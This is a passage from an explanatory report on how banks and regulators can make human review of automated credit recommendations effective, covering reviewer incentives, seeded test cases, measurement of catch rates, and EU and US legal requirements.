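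The objection is stronger when the documents contain less information. At the Indian bank that added a layer of managers, small loans performed worse after senior staff gained the power to overrule the people who knew the customers. The bank Berg studied reduced this problem by assigning each risk manager to particular branches. Loan officers always dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn whose impressions to trust. When a small business lacks reliable accounts, a bank might leave the decision with the officer who knows the client but let an independent reviewer demand missing evidence.

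Independent risk managers also do little to help customers whom the system wrongly refuses. At the bank Berg studied, red applications never reached the risk managers. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of yellow applications kept them from refusing too many, but such a commitment could become a pressure to agree.

### Rotation and bad news about one's own clients

Reviewers may also have to disagree with their own earlier judgements. A loan officer who has managed a client for two years looks bad if the client gets into trouble, and may therefore keep quiet about it. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied this at a multinational bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008). The bank's officers rated small and medium-sized companies every month from 1 (safest) to 5, and bank policy recommended moving each company to another officer after three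 years.

During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more favourable than other banks' ratings of the same companies, and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when the officers expected a successor to take over the file, the difference was 28 percentage points.

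The ratings improved even for companies that then stayed with the same officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. The bank's computer-generated rating, which used only verifiable data, showed no similar pattern, so the change was probably in what the officers reported rather than in the companies.

Hertzberg and colleagues trace the behaviour to the officers' careers. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. When a successor exposed the bad news, the damage was two to four times as great. Suppose that reporting a problem does 1 unit of harm to an officer's career, having a successor expose it does 3, and keeping it hidden does none. The officer does better to report it once the chance of exposure is above one third, and rotation raises that chance. The successor can report problems freely because downgrades in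 the first six months did not hurt an officer's career.

Reviewers who accepted a system's rating last year have a similar reason to defend it this year. Giving the annual review to someone else removes that reason, but the bank loses some knowledge of the client, and the outgoing reviewer may make less effort.

In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found the second problem at an Indian state-owned bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. They studied one-year crop loans to farmers who kept no financial records. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected tenure were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans made in the last month were 22% more likely. These loans would fall due under a successor, and without records the bank could not tell which of the two officers had been careless.

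The same officers became less likely to lend to people with past defaults, which any successor could look up. Both studies rely on fixed rotation dates, so the officers' performance probably did not determine when they moved. Together, the studies suggest that rotation works where the next person can check the file but can do harm where the file contains little to check.

### What reviewers have to answer for

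Making reviewers more accountable can increase agreement, even when the aim is to prevent careless agreement. The effect depends on who must answer to whom, for what, and under what rules and consequences, which are the questions Tetlock and Mellers use to define accountability in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*.

Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock in which people had to justify their opinions to a listener. Those who knew the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's. Those who did not know the listener's views did not shift, and they thought in more complex ways, apparently to prepare for objections from either side.

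Tetlock found this self-criticism when people learned, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify themselves. People who are called to account only after committing themselves mostly look for reasons why they were right, as a psychologist explains in an interview with Government Executive (2017).

Reviewers of automated recommendations can often guess what the people they answer to want. When Allegheny County's analytics team held meetings about overrides, the hotline's staff could tell which decisions they would have to defend. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to. A bank can limit this effect by having someone outside both the sales department and the model's team question reviewers. That person should ask about acceptances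 as well as overrides, and reviewers should know this before they open a file.

What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. In an experiment on simulated flight tasks published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A bank that holds reviewers accountable for speed gets no such benefit and gives them a reason to accept recommendations quickly. Wilkins, whose thesis cites the experiment, notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

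Other results on accountability are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and such pilots may have been more careful anyway.

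*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on the ground rules for accountability, including the distinction between answering for the process and answering for the outcome. A loan officer under process accountability explains which documents they read and how they weighed them, while one under outcome accountability answers for whether the customer repaid.

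The outcomes of a few decisions are a poor guide to whether those decisions were sound. Suppose a loan officer overrides 20 automated refusals, each for a customer with a 10% risk of default, which the bank considers acceptable. Even if every override is sound, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the loans will default. If the bank punishes the officer for that default, the officer learns not to override refusals.

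Process accountability avoids this injustice, but it can turn into paperwork meant to impress superiors. It may also help less with harder judgements. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports that process accountability improved judgement in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where facts have to be considered together. Lending often requires such judgements. For example, the packaging manufacturer's dependence on one customer mattered more because that customer could soon leave.

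Tetlock and Mellers argue that outcomes can also vindicate dissenters whose work colleagues dismissed as careless, if the organisation records who turns out to be right and rewards them. A bank could therefore judge each override by its reasoning, and use outcomes only once a reviewer has made many overrides.

### Time, protection and the power to stop

Four other arrangements directly address the consequences reviewers face for disagreeing. There is good evidence that reviewers face the pressures in the table, but much less evidence that these arrangements work.

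| Arrangement | Pressure it removes | Main cost | Basis for expecting it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload limit | Too little time to find and document an error | More staff or slower decisions | Code reviews became thinner when volume outgrew staff |
| Protection from retaliation | Fear for one's appraisal or job | Harder to remove people who override badly | Staff accounts of the fear, and an analogy with whistleblower law |
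| Escalation past the line manager | Dependence on one superior | Senior reviewers' time | Reasoning about incentives |
| Power to suspend the system | Having to fight the same fault case by case | Manual work during the suspension | Reasoning from known faults |

A caseload limit is expensive because it requires more reviewers. In the earlier example of a hypothetical bank, five reviewers sharing 300 files a day caught 1.2 of the six daily errors. Ten reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each file and catch 3.6. The bank would pay five more reviewers to catch 2.4 more errors a day, or about two days of work per extra error. That is a small expense compared with the loss on a defaulted mortgage, but a large one compared with the loss on a small overdraft. The bank also has to decide what happens to files above the limit, because otherwise managers will press reviewers to clear the backlog.

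In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants preferred to focus on, for example, borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for and to have contact with other reviewers. The workshops recorded participants' experiences but did not test whether redesigning the job would help reviewers catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

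Reviewers need protection from more than dismissal, because a manager can also punish them with a poor appraisal or dull assignments. A bank could keep override counts out of appraisals and require someone outside the department to approve any sanction against a reviewer. In the override threshold model, the reviewer with B = 2, C = 1 and k = 1 overrides when an error is more than 67% likely. If half of k is the manager's displeasure, removing that displeasure lowers the threshold to 50%. Reviewers should still be accountable for the quality of their reasoning, because otherwise those who override badly would go on doing so.

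Escalation gives reviewers a third choice when they have doubts but are not sure enough to override. Suppose that passing the case to an independent specialist costs the reviewer 0.2, that the specialist always reaches the right answer, and that the reviewer still gets the benefit of 2 if there was an error. Escalating then pays when

2p − 0.2 > 0,

or when p is above 10%. This is close to the 9% at which the bank would want an override. The specialist will therefore see many recommendations that turn out to be right, and the bank must not treat these referrals as mistakes. The route also has to bypass anyone with an interest in the answer. At Countrywide, the head of the division decided who could see the internal reviewers' findings.

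An override corrects one case, even if the same fault affects hundreds. Allegheny's hotline workers could reject individual scores, but the database fault affecting those scores persisted for some time. A bank could agree in advance that a named person outside the business line will suspend a system after a set number of confirmed errors. Nobody then has to argue for a suspension while colleagues wait for loans to be approved.

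The trigger for suspending a system has to allow for chance variation in errors. Suppose a system is normally wrong in 2% of cases, and a bank carefully checks a random 100 recommendations each week. If six or more errors trigger a suspension, a system working normally will be suspended by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, or roughly once in 15 months. If the error rate rises to 10%, a single week's sample will trigger a suspension about 94% of the time. The bank also needs staff who can decide cases without the system, because otherwise the person with the power to suspend it will hesitate to do so.

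### Training people to speak up

Airlines have long experience with subordinates who notice a problem but do not challenge their superior. Since the 1980s they have used crew resource management training, in which junior crew members practise voicing concerns and captains practise listening. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer.

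Training is cheaper than a new department and addresses deference to rank, but it does not remove the reasons for that deference. A captain who ignores a warning from the crew shares the danger with them, whereas a branch manager who ignores an analyst may earn a bonus on the loan. Training analysts to speak up is likely to achieve little if the same manager writes their appraisals.

Protecting reviewers who disagree also cannot help those who haven't noticed an error. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid and no superior present to intimidate them. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and on average the students followed almost four of them.

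### Distrusting the overseers

Independent reviewers have interests of their own. A risk manager who is blamed for defaults but not for lost customers has a reason to refuse too many loans, and one who has worked with the same branches for years may go easy on them. The legal scholar Johann Laux therefore proposes to "institutionalise" distrust of human overseers, as democracies do with people in power. Organisations would assume that overseers will sometimes fail through incompetence or bad incentives, and would design oversight to limit the damage. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together.

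In a bank, this would mean rotating the risk managers as well as the loan officers, and having someone outside the risk department check a sample of their refusals. These measures would counter overseers' private interests, but they would also take more staff time and slow decisions. Laux's argument is normative, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Rotation improved ratings in Argentina, but adding a second person did not reduce automation bias in Skitka's cockpit simulations.

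Constant checking could discourage reviewers by signalling distrust, an effect known as the "hidden cost of control". Motivation is one of the conditions for effective oversight in a framework by Sterz and others, cited by Faas and colleagues. Random checks of every reviewer's files would at least avoid singling out the person who disagreed.

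## How can an organisation measure whether its review works?

To calculate what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, a bank first has to measure how many of the system's recommendations were wrong, including those that everyone accepted. It can rotate its risk managers, limit caseloads and check files at random without learning that share.

### The system's own error rate

The bank can draw a random sample of recommendations and have experienced staff decide the same cases from the source documents, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The staff need a definition of "wrong" that doesn't depend on later events. A misread income is wrong whether or not the customer repays, and a rating is wrong if it doesn't fit the evidence available at the time.

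If 15 of 500 sampled recommendations are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. At an error rate of 3%, 200 recommendations contain six errors on average, and the chance that they contain none is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. A reviewer who has accepted 200 in a row has therefore almost certainly missed at least one error.

That does not prove the reviewer never opened the files. Reviewer B in the opening example, who looked for errors and overrode 1% of recommendations, would override nothing in 200 files about 13% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's files resemble the sample. If they are easier and only 0.5% of their recommendations are wrong, there is a 37% chance that 200 files contain no errors.

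### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers find the error. A bank might take an old application, leave out a debt, and put the file in the review queue with the resulting recommendation. The software has to stop the reviewer's decision on a seeded case from taking effect.

If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. For one reviewer who finds 8 of 10, the interval is 49% to 94%. Ten seeded cases for each of five reviewers would therefore give the bank a usable catch rate for the team but very little information about any one reviewer.

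The bank should also insert cases with recommendations it knows to be right and count how often reviewers wrongly override them, because a reviewer who overrode everything would find every seeded error. The seeded errors need to resemble those the system makes. A high catch rate on missing debts doesn't show that reviewers would notice a customer contract about to expire.

### False threats at airports

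Airports have long used seeded cases. In threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was an image it had added. It records every hit and miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from lucky ones. Their yardstick was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

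kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. This formula fitted the airport's data well.

| Reliability | Suitable for | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about an individual | 159 | 324 |
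| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about an individual | 357 | 728 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 images per half-year. If a bank seeded cases at the airport's rate of about 3%, a consumer-loan reviewer with 30 files a day would see more than 100 seeded cases in six months, while a corporate analyst with five files a week would see about four. A bank may need a different number from an airport, but four cases are too few to judge any reviewer.

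Screeners' TIP scores predicted how well they found real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. The odds of finding the item were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP score. But screeners found a larger share of TIP's false threats than of the real items, so TIP is better at ranking screeners than at estimating how many real threats they would catch.

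Airports also use TIP to counter the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulated video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. In research summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including searching in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, but they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

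In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had 71 professional screeners search images for threats, which appeared in either one in eight images or one in two. When threats were common, the screeners reported more real threats and raised more false alarms. She attributes this to a greater readiness to report threats, with no change in the ability to recognise them. A bank that plants many known errors in its review queue may likewise make reviewers readier to override recommendations. Its measured catch rate would then overstate the share of errors they catch when none are planted.

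### A blind second review

Test cases with planted errors contain only errors that somebody thought of. To find others, the organisation can take a sample of cases in which the reviewer accepted the recommendation and send them to a second person, who sees neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. A panel then settles any disagreements between the two reviewers.

Suppose reviewers handle 5,000 recommendations and override 80, and the panel decides that 60 of these overrides were right. The second reviewers examine 400 of the 4,920 accepted files, and the panel confirms errors in eight, or 2%. This implies about 98 missed errors among the accepted files, so the original reviewers caught 60 of about 158 errors, a catch rate of 38%. But eight errors in 400 files are compatible with an error rate between 1% and 3.9%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 55%.

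The second reviewers miss errors too. If they find 80% of seeded errors, the eight they found probably represent ten, and the estimated catch rate drops to 33%. The true rate would be lower still if both sets of reviewers overlooked the same difficult errors, which this correction cannot account for.

### Outcomes with and without review

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposes judging whether a review does more good than harm by comparing outcomes under human oversight with those that would have resulted without it. It suggests not relying on oversight that fails this test.

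A bank can make a simple version of this comparison from its own records. Full automation would have followed every recommendation, so the results differ only where a reviewer overrode one. In the example above, 60 overrides were right and 20 were wrong, so review prevented a net 40 wrong decisions.

This calculation leaves out the effect of review on everyone else. A loan officer who knows that a risk manager will read the file may enter the debts more honestly. Measuring that effect would require a large randomised trial in which some loans skip review. The bank would need nearly 17,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 3% to 2.5%.

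A more ambitious goal is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and the system together do better than either alone. Testing for it requires some decisions that people make without the system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a design in which people make every final decision but receive a recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Researchers can then compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. When they applied the method to a human judge, they found that replacing the judge with a risk score or a large language model would have made classification worse. But most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse by overriding the algorithm, so a bank can't assume that either result applies to its own staff.

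Measurement may also help reviewers improve. Walter reports an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton in which an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions.

### The missing outcomes of refused loans

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

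Customers who received loans are a poor guide to those who were refused. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair they are for all applicants. Suppose the system recommends refusing 1,000 people, reviewers grant loans to 100 of them, and eight default. The reviewers presumably chose the 100 for good reasons, perhaps a severance agreement or a conversation with the owner, so they may not be typical of the 1,000. If all 1,000 had received loans, the default rate could have been anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the other 900 defaulted, to 90.8%, if all of them did.

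When reviewers use information that the algorithm lacks, the data may support only a range like this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for certain measures of error. Further assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if the refused customers were at least as risky as those who received loans, the rate is at least 8%. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses more than 150,000 bail decisions to demonstrate a method for estimating how much hidden factors could change a conclusion.

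Another remedy is to assign applications to reviewers at random, so that each reviewer gets a similar group of applicants. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 60% of applicants, of whom 3% default, and a lenient one approves 80%, of whom 5% default. Defaulters then make up 1.8% of all the strict reviewer's applicants and 4% of the lenient one's. If the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one would, the difference of 2.2 points comes from the extra 20% of applicants whom only the lenient one would approve. About 11% of those applicants default (2.2 ÷ 20), and the bank can decide whether to lend to people like them. The bank still learns nothing about the 20% whom both reviewers would refuse.

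*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that used similar differences between judges to compare them with algorithms, and found that algorithms could outperform some judges. A bank could remove the quarter of the lenient reviewer's approved loans that the system scores as riskiest, which leaves 60% of the applicants. If fewer than 3% of the remaining loans defaulted, the system would have chosen better than the strict reviewer.

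*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' agreement to fill in some of the missing outcomes for applicants whom nearly every expert refuses. This is risky if the experts share a prejudice. With this method, the bank whose credit department turned down a sound company because of an old default in its sector would have recorded the company as a bad risk.

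The most direct way for a bank to learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid is to lend to a few of them. Suppose it lends €2,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off, and 30 default. If each default costs €1,200 and each repaid loan earns €100, the experiment costs €19,000. The estimated default rate for this group is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. The bank should exclude anyone who clearly cannot afford the repayments, because a default also harms the applicant.

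### Results by team and workload

The average catch rate can look acceptable even when one team has stopped checking, so the bank should compare catch rates between teams, between busy and quiet weeks, and before and after sales deadlines. Assigning files at random also helps, because a team with harder files will otherwise look worse than it is.

In airport screening, the effect of time on task depends on workload. Buser describes a study by Meuter and Lacherez in which the hit rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. In her own four-month field study, with sessions of up to an hour, the hit rate also fell over time only under a high workload. Time, workload and the other measured conditions explained 1.8% of the variation in hits, compared with 9.9% for differences between screeners.

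Small differences between teams are hard to confirm. The bank needs about 95 seeded cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%.

An organisation can also measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. If reviewers catch 70% of seeded wrong refusals but only 30% of equally obvious wrong approvals, pressure to lend is a likely reason. If they catch few of either, they may be short of time or skill, or afraid to disagree.

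### How people defeat the measures

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Similarly, a test file at a bank might stand out because the customer has no earlier correspondence.

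Familiarity can also raise scores. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, hit rates rose over the four years even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also warn against relying on TIP alone, because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false threat. Covert tests cover more of the process. In a bank, the equivalent would be to have a colleague apply for a loan at a branch with a prepared set of documents.

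A quota for overrides is worse than no target. Suppose 300 of a bank's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 120 of them without overriding any correct ones. The bank then requires an override rate of 3%, so the reviewer overrides another 180 recommendations chosen arbitrarily. About three of these overrides will correct an error and 177 will create one. The bank ends up with about 350 wrong decisions, compared with 180 before the quota and 300 with no reviewer.

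Review times are just as easy to manipulate, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. But nobody can read a loan file in two seconds, so the bank can use very short times to find decisions that the reviewer couldn't have examined. It shouldn't reward reviewers for longer times, which show only that the file was open.

People are more tempted to manipulate a measure when the stakes are higher. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores. Reviewers at a bank have less reason to hide their mistakes if the bank uses its results mainly to adjust workloads, training and the software.

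### Choosing between automation, review and human decision

With these estimates, the bank can compare the cost of each arrangement by adding the harm from wrong decisions to the cost of staff time. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 applications. The last three columns show the total cost for different amounts of harm per wrong decision, including harm to customers.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Staff cost | €200 per error | €500 per error | €2,000 per error |
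|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 300 | €0 | **€60,000** | €150,000 | €600,000 |
| Review of the most uncertain fifth | 240 | €20,000 | €68,000 | **€140,000** | €500,000 |
| Review of every file | 210 | €50,000 | €92,000 | €155,000 | **€470,000** |
| People decide without the system | 600 | €167,000 | €287,000 | €467,000 | €1,367,000 |

Reviewing only the fifth of cases where the system is uncertain prevents 60 errors for €20,000, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than about €333. Reviewing every case prevents another 30 errors for an additional €30,000, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than €1,000. If an error costs less than €333, the bank should automate. Leaving the decision to people makes sense only where they make far fewer errors than in this example, perhaps for unusual businesses that the system has rarely seen.

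Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a similar rule for AI agents. An organisation sets a reliability target and chooses the cheapest form of oversight that meets it. It then tests that choice on new cases, since the option may have looked best on the original cases by luck. The researchers tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 cases from medical audits, and found that a system's accuracy alone does not determine how much review it needs. Two systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases without help, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

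The choice also depends on how many errors reviewers catch in their normal jobs. If a full review prevents 90 errors in a quiet trial but only 20 when the same staff have sales targets and a backlog, the cost of preventing one error rises from about €560 to €2,500. The bank should therefore base its decision on catch rates measured during normal work.

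## What do laws and bank supervisors require of human review?

Most of the main laws on automated decisions expect the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, and some also require competence. Very few deal with caseloads, bonuses or managers who dislike overrides. These laws also don't require a bank to measure what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch during normal work.

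### When a credit score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

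The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes regulators who tried to close this loophole. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Both expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to disagree. In 2025 the UK wrote the test of "meaningful human involvement" into its data protection law.

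The *SCHUFA* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) (Case C‑634/21, 2023) dealt with a different gap. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after the credit agency Schufa supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, Schufa told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

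On that view, nobody would have had to give OQ a full explanation. Schufa could say it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not know how Schufa calculated the score. The court avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision. Schufa calculated the score automatically, and a German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. An agency's score therefore falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

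After this ruling, an employee's signature on the refusal is not enough to take the score outside Article 22. The court did not say how much influence counts as strong, and relied on the German court's finding about what banks usually do. Suppose lenders refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Their staff may have read all 100 files and found two exceptions, or may never have opened the files of the 98 they refused. The score has the same influence on the outcomes either way, so even careful reviewers might not change its legal status if they nearly always agree with it.

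The ruling concerns a score that one company passes to another, and the court's argument about the gap depended on three parties being involved. The ruling does not settle cases where a bank calculates its own rating and its own staff review it. In those cases, the bank still has to show that the staff's involvement is real.

In February 2025, the CJEU added that people must be given an explanation that lets them understand and challenge an automated credit assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*. Both rulings strengthen the applicant's position, but neither addresses the working conditions of the person reviewing the application.

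### The AI Act's requirements for banks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* explains that banks must also monitor the system, keep logs and report incidents. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

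Banks can meet some of the EU AI Act's requirements by following existing financial rules. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, has confirmed that the Act does not allow this for human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

"Support" could be read to include enough time, but the two articles do not limit caseloads or mention pay. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for having no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long oversight should last. A bank could train its reviewers to recognise automation bias and then give them more files than they can read, without clearly breaking either article.

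The Act's credit rules protect individuals, so they do not cover the packaging manufacturer's €8 million facility described earlier. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the traffic lights in German banks may also fall outside the Act. The GDPR covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

### A right to human intervention for borrowers

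Consumers will gain a broader right on 20 November 2026, when national laws based on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) start to apply. Article 18 covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision, so a lender cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

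The man whose severance pay the system ignored could use this right to show the lender his agreement. But the same article lets lenders grant credit only when the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. So a reviewer who wants to reverse a refusal needs evidence about the applicant's finances.

Article 18 does not specify who must carry out the review or set a minimum time for it. A bank could give the review to the same advisor who followed the system's recommendation the first time, and who would have to admit a mistake to change the result. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that the safeguards will help consumers much.

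National laws may also leave important details open. In slides on Germany's draft bill, Martin Muller noted that the bill included the directive's duties on creditworthiness but did not specify what lenders must explain about their decisions.

The directive regulates pay more closely than the other rules compared here. Lenders must pay staff who assess creditworthiness in a way that avoids conflicts of interest, and in particular must not tie their pay to the number or proportion of applications accepted. This would rule out a bonus for each approved loan. The specific ban does not mention the amount lent, which determined half of the bonus formula in the US pilot, although the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest might cover it. A bank could also argue that an advisor who only types in the customer's details does not assess creditworthiness. However, at the European bank that Berg,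 Puri and Rocholl studied, officers got loans past the cut-off through the details they typed in.

### Effective challenge in US banks

US regulators focus more on models than on individual decisions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011.

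The guidance recommends "effective challenge", a critical examination of a model by people with the expertise to assess it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get any necessary changes made. It also warns of conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between a model's developers and its validators.

A specialist who shows that the model underestimates the risk of all seasonal businesses is carrying out effective challenge, while a loan officer deciding whether to override the score for one restaurant is not. The specialist can remove a fault that loan officers would otherwise have to notice file by file, but the guidance sets no limits on the officers' caseloads or bonuses. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but does not recommend the same comparison for staff overrides.

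The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance may therefore cover a bank's credit score but not the program that drafts the accompanying memorandum, even though the credit committee reads the score and memorandum together. The Federal Reserve lets banks decide, through their own risk management, what controls the excluded tools need.

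Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators said they plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

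California's privacy regulations set a more precise test for human involvement in individual decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who signed 50 decisions in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, would probably fail this test even with the authority to change them. Businesses already using such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. However, California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the test may apply to few bank loans.

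### What bank supervisors expect

The European Banking Authority (EBA) said in November 2025 that it saw no immediate need for new guidelines on AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. It planned to spend 2026 and 2027 helping national authorities supervise banks consistently.

In an interview published in May 2026, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at several points in the process, not only at the end. This would help with the drafted credit memorandum, because an analyst could check the borrower's figures before the software used them for a rating.

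More checks take more of reviewers' time, but some banks are planning to employ fewer people. *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, the Business Times article that included the interview, also reported that HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices. The EBA officials did not say how many files a reviewer should handle.

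The Monetary Authority of Singapore also included human oversight in the AI risk management guidelines it proposed for financial institutions in November 2025.

### Where the rules leave gaps

The table compares what the rules require of reviewers. For the US guidance, the reviewers are the experts who challenge the model.

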